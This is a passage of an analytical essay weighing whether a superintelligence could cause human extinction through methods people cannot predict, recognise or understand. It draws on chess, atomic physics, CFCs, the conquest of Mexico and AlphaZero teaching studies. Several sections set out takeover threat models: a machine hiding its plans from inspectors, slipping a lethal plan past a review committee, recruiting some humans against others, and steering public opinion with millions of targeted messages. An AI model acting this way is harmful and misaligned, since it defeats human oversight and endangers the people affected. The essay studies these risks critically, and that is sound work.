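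A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, objects that unpredictable steps can produce a predictable total without any intelligence, as coin tosses do. In 1,000 tosses, any particular sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>, but the number of heads will almost certainly lie between 450 and 550. However, the odds on each toss are enough to predict the total for coins. The odds on each move are not enough to predict Deep Blue's result, because RandomBlue has the same odds on every move and gets the opposite result. You also need to know that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win.

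To predict an outcome without predicting the method, a forecaster has to know how powerful a system is compared with the obstacles in its way, as well as what it aims at. With a thermostat, you can predict that a room will stay at 20 degrees without knowing when the heating will come on. But if someone leaves the front door open in a hard frost, the boiler may be too weak to keep up, and then the prediction fails even though the thermostat works perfectly.

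### How far the chess case carries over

The inference is sound in chess because everyone knows the stronger player's goal, the rules don't change, the stronger player has a track record, and it is possible to play better than the weaker player does. A superintelligence acting in the world would meet some of these conditions much better than others.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote the criterion by which it chose its moves. Nobody writes the goals of today's AI systems this way. Arbital suggests a partial substitute for knowing the goal. If people found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, observers might predict, as Tegmark does, that a superintelligence would gather resources, even if they didn't know its final goal. But winning at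 chess means defeating the opponent, whereas a superintelligence could achieve all its goals without anyone dying. Vingean uncertainty supports the prediction that the superintelligence will reach its goal, but predicting human extinction also requires steps 3 and 4, lethality and motive.

The rules of the world make the outcome harder to predict than the rules of chess do. The laws of physics don't change, but people know them incompletely, and a machine could break human laws. Arbital's example of the program that pays a bystander to punch its opponent shows how a machine might gain from this. People could also make moves that chess forbids. They could refuse to connect a machine to a power grid or shut it down at the first sign of trouble, while a chess player may not remove the opponent's queen before the game or switch the computer off halfway through. Humans also start with nearly all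 the factories and weapons, and handicap games in chess show that a large enough head start can make up for less skill.

The biggest gap is the track record, and Deep Blue shows how much one matters. Kasparov, then world champion, beat it 4–2 in February 1996, but it won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. A spectator who was certain before the rematch that Deep Blue would win would have been right, but for poor reasons. People can be nearly certain about Stockfish today because programs like it have played so many games. Statisticians use those games to calculate Elo ratings, which measure playing strength and predict the score between two players.

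No superintelligence has a track record. Defenders of the argument can say that a superintelligence doesn't need one because it is superior by definition, but the definition covers only thinking and doesn't establish whether a particular machine is superintelligent. A track record would also have shown how reliably better thinking leads to physical control over billions of people who are trying to prevent it.

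The last condition fails in noughts and crosses, where a competent human can always draw. A perfect opponent may still be unpredictable, since it can open in any of the nine squares without spoiling the draw, but it cannot force a win. Draughts falls between noughts and crosses and chess. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and the best human players came close to playing that well. When the champion Marion Tinsley played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, they drew 33 of their 39 games. Chess may well be a draw with perfect play too, but humans play so far below that level that Stockfish beats them anyway. The outcome therefore depends on how close the weaker side already is to the best possible play.

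In most practical matters, people are clearly far from the limit of what intelligence can achieve, since each generation invents things that the one before could not. In a few, they have already reached it. No amount of intelligence improves a gambler's odds on a fair roulette wheel, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Overall there is plenty of room for superhuman skill, but causing human extinction is a more specific task. Humans can avoid extinction without defeating the machine, as long as some of them survive, and superiority at most tasks doesn't guarantee that the machine can prevent that.

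### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) tries to formalize Vinge's principle. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He argues by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

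This is the chess argument extended to every field. It relies only on the definition of superintelligence, not on facts about real machines. The same reasoning shows that an amateur can't fully predict a grandmaster. It would also apply to a superhuman doctor, whose patients would welcome treatments that no human doctor could have predicted. The proof therefore does not show that an unpredictable machine is dangerous.

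The proof's weakest step is the one from making the same decisions to being equally smart. Someone who reads a machine's plan before the machine acts can predict every step, and perhaps copy the plan, even if they couldn't have devised it. An engineer who learned to read plans from a system's internal workings would be in this position. The proof therefore covers people who predict by their own reasoning, but not those who predict by inspecting the machine. Inspection can fail, though, because a machine might hide its plans, and people who can read a plan don't always understand what it will do.

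Yampolskiy concedes that predictions can still be better than random. He proposes measuring unpredictability by how much a forecaster's beliefs change after seeing what the system does, and suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the two. He offers no measurements to support this rule, and it cannot hold everywhere. In noughts and crosses, for example, once an opponent plays perfectly, greater intelligence would not make its moves more surprising.

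Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, although people can still make AI safer. The proof doesn't establish that impossibility. Engineers can ensure that a lift never moves with its doors open without predicting which floors the passengers will choose. To guarantee safety, one must show that none of the system's available actions does harm, but one needn't know which action it will take. In a domain as complex as the real world, nobody can list all the available actions, so such a guarantee would be very hard to give. That difficulty may justify Yampolskiy's pessimism in practice, even though the proof doesn't.

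His own paper also includes evidence that outcomes can be easier to predict than steps. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied simple computer models with no known shortcut for working out their detailed behaviour other than running them step by step. They found that a description that ignores the small details could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of them. Whether humans survive is a question about large-scale behaviour, so the finding suggests that the answer may be predictable, though not what it is.

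### Nielsen's reply

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity, and 13 did so, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of them was the physicist Michael Nielsen, whose reply Yampolskiy quotes at length. Vinge had described the world after superintelligence as unknowable, but Nielsen found it "ridiculous to claim that we can't make useful predictions" about it, even if those predictions became much less reliable. To make a useful prediction, it is enough to consider some futures more likely than others.

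Nielsen proposed to start by excluding what the laws of physics forbid. Relativity, for example, gives strong reasons to think that no machine will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists worked out from principles established since the 1920s that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be, and sometimes without any new physics. Bostrom, another of the commenters, made a positive prediction of the same kind. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, without needing to describe its spacecraft.

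In his answer, Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain, and he defended only the weaker claim that progress after superintelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He still favoured the stronger claim intuitively, but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. In *Singularity*, a message to the discussion that followed, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally.

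The milder claim is also the one that the argument about extinction needs, because the argument predicts the result without predicting the methods. If people could know nothing about the world after superintelligence, they could not predict extinction any more than survival. Arbital says explicitly that Vingean uncertainty does not mean we can know nothing about smarter minds.

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen (2011) multiplies ranges of probabilities for three events: human-level AI within 100 years, rapid self-improvement by such AI, and a complete transformation of the world as a result. He concludes that a moderate person would give all three together a probability of roughly 1 to 50 per cent. Nielsen did not think that predictability made AI safe. In a later talk, *ASI existential risk*, he locates the fundamental danger in the raw power that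 superintelligence would confer, whether or not a machine escapes human control.

Ruling out methods with physics has a great advantage over studying threats one at a time because it also covers methods nobody has thought of. No one has to list every possible perpetual-motion machine to know that none will work. But the known limits do little to protect people. A signal at the speed of light can reach the far side of the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, so that speed limit hardly slows an attacker down. No known physical law forbids the extinction of a species either, and many species have gone extinct without any technology being involved.

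Limits on particular tasks are more useful, because defenders can build on them. For example, mathematicians have proved that nobody, however intelligent, can break a one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, if its users keep the key secret and never reuse it. A machine could still get the message by bribing the clerk who keeps the key, so a proof that one method fails does not show that the goal is unattainable.

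## Methods we would not recognise if shown them

An unrecognisable method relies on facts people don't know, so they would expect it to fail even if they saw the complete plan. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls an agent that can use such methods strongly cognitively uncontainable.

We can use probabilities to distinguish an unrecognisable method from an unforeseen one. Let K be everything the observer already knows and F the facts he is missing. An unforeseen method has never occurred to him, but P(success | plan, K) is high, so he expects it to work as soon as someone shows him the plan. For an unrecognisable method, P(success | plan, K) is low and only P(success | plan, K, F) is high, so he will expect the plan to fail until he learns F, however often he reads it.

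### The blueprint of an air conditioner

Yudkowsky's tenth-century observer receives the blueprint of a machine that pumps a fluid round a sealed loop of pipe. A compressor squeezes the fluid while it is a gas, which heats it. The hot gas gives off heat outdoors and turns into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a part of the loop at much lower pressure, where it evaporates, becomes very cold and absorbs heat from the air in the room.

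The observer might know that evaporating water cools things, because people had kept water cool in porous jars since ancient times. But the blueprint shows a sealed pipe that lets no water out and a compressor that gets hot, so he might well expect the machine to warm the house. Thinking harder would not help him much, because he could not work out what a gas does under high pressure from anything he has seen. People needed centuries of experiments to find out. Robert Boyle published his law relating the pressure and volume of a gas in 1662, and Jacob Perkins patented a refrigerating machine that used the cycle in the blueprint in 1834.

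A weak chess player knows all the rules. If a stronger player shows him a forced checkmate in four moves, he can check every possible reply and confirm that it works, and with enough time he could have found it himself. He lacks the ability to search through enough possibilities, whereas the tenth-century observer lacks facts, which he can get only by experiment or from someone who has them.

Faster thinking lets a machine search through more possibilities, but it doesn't directly supply facts. A superintelligence would have to get those from experiments or from data that people had already collected without seeing what it implied. People have occasionally found facts in the second way. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described blood changes in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and that others reported the opposite effects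 from fish oil. Nobody had connected the two findings. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial found that it helped some patients. A machine that had read every published paper might find many more such connections, but it would still need trials to learn which held up.

Yudkowsky points out that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, even though people in both centuries were *Homo sapiens*. He takes this as a sign of how much further a superior mind might go. But the difference between the two centuries came from accumulated knowledge, as Henrich's account of human success would predict, so the comparison is poor evidence about what a better brain could do without that knowledge.

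Unrecognisable methods would also defeat an obvious safeguard. Suppose a committee reviews every plan that a machine proposes and rejects any it expects to kill people. The committee would catch an unforeseen method, because its members would understand the danger once they read the plan, but it would approve an unrecognisable one that looked harmless or pointless. It could instead reject everything its members didn't fully understand, but under that rule a tenth-century committee would have rejected useful inventions such as the air conditioner.

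### Rich domains

How often people lack the relevant facts depends on how rich the domain is. According to *Rich domain*, a companion to the Arbital entry, a domain is rich only if it has a huge number of possible strategies and its known workings don't let people easily prove that some event or goal is out of reach. Chess as a pure set of rules is too large to search, but the rules guarantee that nothing outside the board will decide the game. That guarantee doesn't hold for chess between real people, since a player can cheat. The entry therefore ranks even real-world noughts and crosses as richer than abstract chess and Go, and ranks the human brain, the Internet and the world as a whole higher still.

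Engineers have been surprised in a domain they took to be narrow by a program far less intelligent than they were. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex described an experiment in which a computer program evolved electronic circuits by trial and error. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the successful circuits worked instead as a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying a regular signal from nearby computers. An engineer with only the circuit diagram would not have expected it to work, because the diagram didn't show the computers. The engineer would not have needed any undiscovered physics to understand the circuit, only knowledge of what else was in the laboratory.

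Yudkowsky argues that almost all real problems lie in rich domains because almost everything in the world affects many other things. Even a pebble and the Moon attract each other by gravity. But nobody could steer the Moon with a pebble, so a connection between two things doesn't by itself give anyone a useful option. Yudkowsky's practical proposal is more modest. As a rule for careful engineers rather than a measurement, he would assume at least a one in three chance that a superintelligence has strategies people can't anticipate, unless its options are as limited as those of a machine that only reports which mathematical statements follow from the standard axioms.

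Defenders give two reasons to expect methods we would not recognise even if shown them. The first is that people only partly understand many important domains. Human psychology is the usual example, because it is complicated and people have often found surprising ways to influence it. In December 1997 an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with rapidly flashing red and blue light sent nearly 700 viewers in Japan to hospital, most of them children and some with seizures. The animators did not foresee this, but neurologists had known for decades that flashing light can set off seizures, and one of them could have recognised the danger from the storyboard. Since a method that one person cannot recognise may be obvious to another, a defender of the argument needs methods that no human specialist would recognise.

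The other reason is that past generations repeatedly encountered technologies they would not have believed possible, and it would be odd if ours were the first to know every fact that matters. We can test this by checking how far ahead specialists foresaw each one.

### Atomic energy

Specialists began to discuss atomic explosions more than 40 years before anyone set one off. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the debate to 1903, when the chemist Frederick Soddy called the Earth a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his novel *The World Set Free*, an idea that Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) credits to Soddy's book on radium. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, discussed the novel in an August 1914 interview, the New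 Zealand Herald's *Radio Activity*. He called the bombs a dream of the future because nobody had found a way to change how fast radioactive substances release their energy. Even extreme heat and cold had no apparent effect.

Rutherford made his best-known remark about atomic power at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has him warning that hopes of getting power from atoms were "the merest moonshine". The fuller wording that Badash and colleagues give covers only what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", though writers often quote the remark as a blunder. His biographer A. S. Eve records a stronger version, in which Rutherford doubted that people would ever control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

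Rutherford had good reasons for his view. Experimenters at the time fired protons at lithium. Each nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experimenters put in roughly six million times as much energy as they got out. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, compares the method to making antimatter in an accelerator and using it as fuel. Rutherford was right about this method, and no power station has ever used it.

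The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. He later recalled thinking of a way round the problem while crossing a street near Russell Square, although historians dispute the exact timing. If an atom of some element split when hit by a neutron and released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms and release four, so the reaction would supply its own projectiles. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work. He first suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. The patent also relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, so a physicist who read it in 1935 could reasonably have dismissed it.

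The missing fact was nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large pieces. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been causing it since 1934 by bombarding uranium with neutrons, but they thought they had made elements heavier than uranium. That same year, the chemist Ida Noddack suggested the nucleus might have broken apart, but hardly anyone took her seriously. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in Berlin in December 1938. Badash and colleagues note that physicists already knew enough about the masses of nuclei to work out that splitting a heavy one would release energy, yet nobody seems to have discussed doing it.

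If someone had shown Rutherford the design of an atomic bomb in 1933, he would probably have expected the device to do nothing. He knew about neutrons and that mass can turn into energy, but he didn't know that uranium splits and gives off more neutrons when a neutron hits it. Even the best specialist alive could not have recognised the method until early 1939, about six and a half years before the bomb was used in August 1945. For more than four years before 1939, experts had been splitting uranium in their laboratories and misreading the results. This is the best historical support for the claim that people can fail to recognise a dangerous method even with much of the evidence in front of them.

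This history also shows how much people can foresee without knowing the mechanism. Soddy's warning came 42 years before the bomb, and Szilard's idea about 12. In 1934 the theorist Lev Landau said that a reaction started by neutrons would be enough if it released more neutrons. Each man described the kind of thing to look for without knowing where to find it. They could do so because human scientists were making and publishing the discoveries, whereas a machine that worked out something comparable would not need to publish it.

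### What the sceptics got wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experts who dismiss a drastic change because it feels crazy can miss what is coming. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the companion site to their book, tells how Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to consult Fermi about a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and, when pressed, put the chance at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument Fermi could have had for his number.

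This conversation took place in early 1939, after the discovery of fission but before anyone had published a measurement of whether uranium gave off enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A low estimate was therefore not foolish. One success doesn't show that 10 per cent was too low, since events that unlikely do sometimes happen. Similar scepticism had also often been correct. For example, nobody has ever found the detonator that Soddy imagined for ordinary matter. But Rabi's point still holds, because a 10 per cent chance was enough to justify precautions.

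Specialists had no such warning that the air conditioner's working fluid would damage the ozone layer. From about 1930, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, and later in air conditioners, because they were safer than the poisonous gases in earlier machines. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues, who had measured CFCs over the Atlantic, saw no conceivable hazard in them. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight would break up CFCs high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs.

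CFCs were in use for more than 40 years before any specialist recognised the danger to the ozone layer. They are a closer match for Tegmark's banal side effect than a weapon is, because their makers wanted only a safe way to keep food cold. People were also lucky that industry had chosen compounds of chlorine rather than bromine. In his Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen said that bromine destroys ozone much more effectively, and he thought that using it could have caused catastrophic damage before anyone understood the cause. But people found the cause in time, and ozone loss on the scale they saw would not have killed everyone.

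A more recent example is mirror bacteria, a danger that hardly anyone had discussed before a group of scientists published a warning about it in December 2024. Nobody has made such bacteria yet, so the specialists identified the danger before it could do any harm. Still, a list of possible catastrophes drawn up a few years earlier would probably have left it out.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) treats this as a recurring problem, because deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, ends its list of destructive technologies with ones that nobody has "yet concretely anticipated".

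The record supports the historical argument up to a point. People have repeatedly lacked facts that mattered a great deal, discovering some decades before they had serious effects and others only afterwards. None of these surprises killed everyone, but that is weak reassurance, since nobody would be left to record one that did. The record cannot show how fast a machine could find such facts or turn one into a working weapon, because each discovery took many people years of work.

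### The conquest of Mexico

Defenders of the argument often turn from inventions to wars between societies with unequal technology. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page on the companion site, claims that groups of humans have repeatedly exploited fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. The most common example is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. By August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire, which ruled millions of people.

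The Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, had never seen guns before the Spaniards arrived. A craftsman who examined an unloaded gun would have had no reason to expect it to kill a man at a distance, but its effects were plain after one battle. The *Florentine Codex*, a sixteenth-century history that Nahua scholars compiled with a Spanish friar, describes how Mexica warriors learned to zigzag under fire and drop to the ground when a cannon was about to go off. In the summer of 1520 they drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed several hundred of them, so guns alone had clearly not decided the war.

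Cortés came back with tens of thousands of indigenous allies. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, who had fought the Spaniards in 1519 and could probably have destroyed them with a sustained attack. They chose an alliance instead. The alliance later brought them exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms, according to *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an online discussion. The Mexica understood this tactic, since they had made and broken alliances themselves. A machine that recruited some humans against others would likewise be using an old and familiar method.

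Disease was also a major cause of the city's fall. Smallpox arrived in 1520, while Cortés was preparing to return, and killed a large part of the population, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. Many of the Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children, but nobody on either side knew why. Many Spaniards attributed the epidemic to God, and scientists did not establish that germs cause disease until the nineteenth century.

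Neither the Mexica nor the Spaniards could understand the deadliest part of the conquest, a disease that Cortés's expedition spread without meaning to. Cortés benefited from the disease, but it would have killed just as many people if the Spaniards had been less intelligent. The case is therefore weak evidence that superior intelligence leads to killing by incomprehensible methods. Where the Spaniards did plan well, mainly in their diplomacy, the Mexica could understand the method.

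The conquest supports the side-effect version of step 4 better, since the invaders caused mass death without choosing a weapon, but it is much weaker evidence for extinction. Further epidemics, forced labour and hunger reduced the population of central Mexico by well over half in the following century, yet more than a million and a half people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. The conquerors also wanted the survivors alive, to pay tribute and work the land.

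### What known physics rules out

Critics can answer that the tenth century is a poor guide because people then knew almost no physics and we now know a great deal. In some domains that knowledge sets firm limits. No chemical reagent will ever turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist, because that would require reducing the number of protons in each nucleus from 82 to 79, and chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around atoms.

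But that limit, like the proof about one-time pads, rules out one method of reaching the goal, but not the goal itself. Between 2015 and 2018, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, turned lead into gold. When beams of lead nuclei passed very close to each other, some of the nuclei lost three protons and became gold. This made about 29 trillionths of a gram, which lasted a tiny fraction of a second.

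The physicist Sean Carroll argues more broadly, in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), that physicists already know all the laws that govern the matter in everyday life, including human bodies. He accepts that much remains unknown about dark matter, black holes and the early universe. But if an unknown particle interacted strongly with ordinary matter, he reasons, collisions between ordinary particles would produce it, and experimenters would have found it by now. Any particle they have missed must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to affect everyday objects. Other experiments rule out new long-range forces strong enough to matter. If Carroll is right, no machine will discover a new force that can kill people from a distance.

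Physicists have wrongly thought themselves nearly finished before. In 1894 Albert Michelson thought they had probably firmly established most of the great underlying principles, but X-rays and radioactivity were discovered within two years. Carroll's claim has a better basis than Michelson's did. In 1894 nobody could explain why the Sun shines, so there was an obvious gap in the physics of ordinary things. Carroll relies on a theory that specifies the range of energies over which it should hold, and experiments have covered that range thoroughly. He could still be wrong, but the mistake physicists made in the 1890s is only weak evidence that he is.

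The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, provides a weaker limit. If physics allowed travel faster than light, older civilisations could have reached Earth from very far away, and their absence would be even harder to explain. That is some evidence that no agent, however intelligent, can travel so fast, but it is weak because there may be no other civilisations nearby, or none at all. It also concerns space travel, whereas a method that killed everyone on one planet might leave nothing for astronomers elsewhere to see.

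The main reply to Carroll is that people can know the laws of physics without knowing everything they permit. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found that a ceramic could conduct electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any known material, and within a year other researchers had raised the record to roughly four times what it was before that discovery. Physicists had known the relevant laws since the 1920s, but nobody had predicted the result, and physicists still don't agree on how these ceramics superconduct. Such surprises persist because atoms can be combined in so many ways. Chemists often estimate that about 10<sup>60</sup> drug-like small molecules could exist, but they have recorded only a few hundred million substances of any kind.

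If the fundamental laws are complete, the difference between what can be found by search and what must be learned as fact is a matter of degree. In principle, a mind with unlimited computing power could derive the behaviour of every material and every cell from the laws, just as it could derive the best move in chess. In practice nobody can, so people have to learn most such facts by experiment, and a superintelligence might have to as well. Carroll's argument therefore implies that an attack through new fundamental physics is very unlikely, but it leaves room for unrecognisable methods in materials, biology and psychology that work through forces physicists already understand, as every poison and epidemic in history has.

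Some defenders of the argument think it doesn't need such methods. *Book Review*, an online review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, agrees that a superintelligence would invent technologies nobody is considering, but says the machine would get what it wants even without them. That may be right, but the machine's task would be harder. People who could read its plans would then have a fair chance of noticing a lethal one before they approved it.

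## Methods that humans could never understand

Unlike an unrecognisable method, an inexplicable one would make no sense to humans even after someone supplied the missing facts, just as an air conditioner makes no sense to a chimpanzee. Some scientists doubt that humans could ever be in the chimpanzee's position.

A person might fail to understand a method because a lifetime is too short to learn it, or because no amount of time, paper and teaching would make it clear. The method is strictly inexplicable only in the second case, and philosophers disagree about whether humans can fail in that way.

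### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. He compares minds to computers, since a simple computer can run every program that a far more powerful one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human thought reached a similar universality when people became able to invent and criticise explanations, and that this is why they can understand things as remote from everyday life as the inside of a star. In his view, minds past that threshold differ only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with machines. He argues that claiming another intelligence could grasp what humans never could, even with such help, amounts to calling the world inexplicable, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

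In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that superintelligent machines are possible, but doubts that people would find them as incomprehensible as dogs find people. He argues from the theory of computation. A finite automaton, one of the simplest machines in that theory, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can tell whether the number of brackets in a row is even, but it can't check whether the brackets in a row of any length all pair up, because it runs out of states to count with. A Turing machine, which also has an unlimited tape to write on, can do this. No realistic computer that anyone has proposed surpasses Turing machines in the same way, because a Turing machine can simulate all of them, though sometimes far more slowly.

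Aaronson concludes that a mind running at ten thousand times human speed would be impressive but not beyond human understanding. People could still follow what it did, though only "in extreme slow motion". At that speed, a person would need about 27 years to work through one day of the machine's thought.

Humans do seem to be above this threshold. Alan Turing based his machine on a clerk working with pencil and paper. A patient person with enough paper can carry out any program by hand, while a chimpanzee can't follow written instructions.

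### Following the steps without understanding them

A person can carry out a computation without understanding it, however. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives. His answers convince Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language, but he has no idea what the conversation is about.

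Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand anything, a view Aaronson calls a philosophical dead end. People who think machines can understand usually reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands, even though the man doesn't. But that reply weakens Aaronson's own argument, because someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would be part of a system that understood the plan, and might personally understand none of it. So Aaronson's argument shows that people could reproduce the machine's reasoning, given enough time, but not that they would know why the plan worked.

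Deutsch counts people as understanding something only when they have a good explanation of it, so working by rote is not enough. The theory of computation alone can't establish that humans could understand everything in this sense. Chimpanzee neurons are much like human ones, and with the right wiring and enough extra memory they could presumably compute anything, yet no chimpanzee understands refrigeration. What a creature can understand depends on the ways of thinking it has or can learn. Deutsch's confidence that human ways of thinking have no limit therefore rests largely on the success of science so far. That record is impressive, but it would look much the same if there were problems that nobody could state.

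In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to things that humans can. McGinn thinks humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He argues that people can't discover it through introspection, which reveals their experience but not the brain, or by observing the brain, which reveals only physical things arranged in space. Reasoning from those observations, he argues, leads only to more concepts of the same kind.

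McGinn thinks the link between the brain and consciousness is an ordinary part of nature, not a miracle, and that another kind of mind might find it simple. This answers Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism, because everything in nature can follow laws even if one species can't understand some of them.

Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't ask about them. Humans can ask about consciousness, so the monkey isn't an example of a mind that understands a question but could never understand the answer. Dennett's point would also apply to a lethal method, since people who noticed others dying could at least ask why. But being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer, so the dispute remains open. People are also still working on McGinn's best example,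 and we can't tell from their lack of success so far whether the problem is beyond human understanding or just hard.

### Cloud laws

An agent can exploit a regularity without understanding it. Doctors have used anaesthetics to make patients unconscious since the 1840s, although nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness. The economist Noah Smith suggests on his blog Noahpinion that machines may do this on a much larger scale. In 2026 he wrote about "cloud laws", regularities that technology can exploit but that are "too diffuse and complex for an individual human being to either intuit or communicate".

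Smith's main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind it, with little success. Then language models learned to write fluently from enormous amounts of text, and nobody can turn what they learned into textbook rules. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air might also obey cloud laws. Biology offers some support. The AI system AlphaFold accurately predicts the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences, but biologists can't state a short rule for making the same predictions. They can still understand a predicted shape and check it in the laboratory.

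A cloud law is hard to understand because it has too many parts, even if each part is simple. Smith describes something similar at Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, not even Zeiss's employees know how the company does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among them. Yet humans make the mirrors, and each trick is presumably simple enough for one person to learn.

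Deutsch could therefore say that people fail to grasp cloud laws only because they lack memory, a limit he already accepts. Whether the limit is memory or understanding hardly matters to someone who has to judge a machine's plan. Suppose a machine used a cloud law of public opinion to choose millions of small messages aimed at turning a population against its government. People could understand the aim and any one message, but they could not work out from the messages whether the plan would succeed.

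Smith presents cloud laws as a conjecture and as a hope for science, not as a warning. Nobody has shown that language lacks a simpler theory, and researchers can already interpret some of what happens inside language models.

### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

One way to test whether people can understand machine knowledge is to try to teach it to them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in PNAS), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this with knowledge from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess solely by playing against itself.

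The researchers looked for patterns in the chess program's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from the lines it rejected. They called these patterns concepts, and kept the ones that they could teach to another AI system and that contained something missing from human games. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one just below 2700.

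The grandmasters first tried to solve a set of positions on their own. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for the same positions. Finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

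In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a pawn could attack it, and retreated to that same square only after the pawn had advanced. The detour weakened the cover around the enemy king, so a queen sacrifice would work several moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the four positions on this concept beforehand, but solved two of four new ones afterwards.

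The sample was tiny. Three players had 12 positions in each test and the fourth had 16, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player improved by only one position. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help, so easier positions in the final test could explain some of the improvement. Learning also sometimes failed. One player chose AlphaZero's move in a position from the first test but missed its move in a later position on the same concept.

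Schut and colleagues had thrown out the concepts they couldn't teach to another machine. So even if the gains are real, the study suggests only that humans can learn some superhuman knowledge, and it doesn't measure how much they can't learn. The players were also among the best in the world, and they still missed more than half of the moves after the lessons.

### Proofs that nobody understands yet

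Mathematics provides a harder test, because people can verify that a result is true without understanding its proof. A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) describes understanding as knowing why a proof works and being able to extend it to new contexts. In 2026, AI systems produced results that people had verified but did not understand, and one that experts understood within days.

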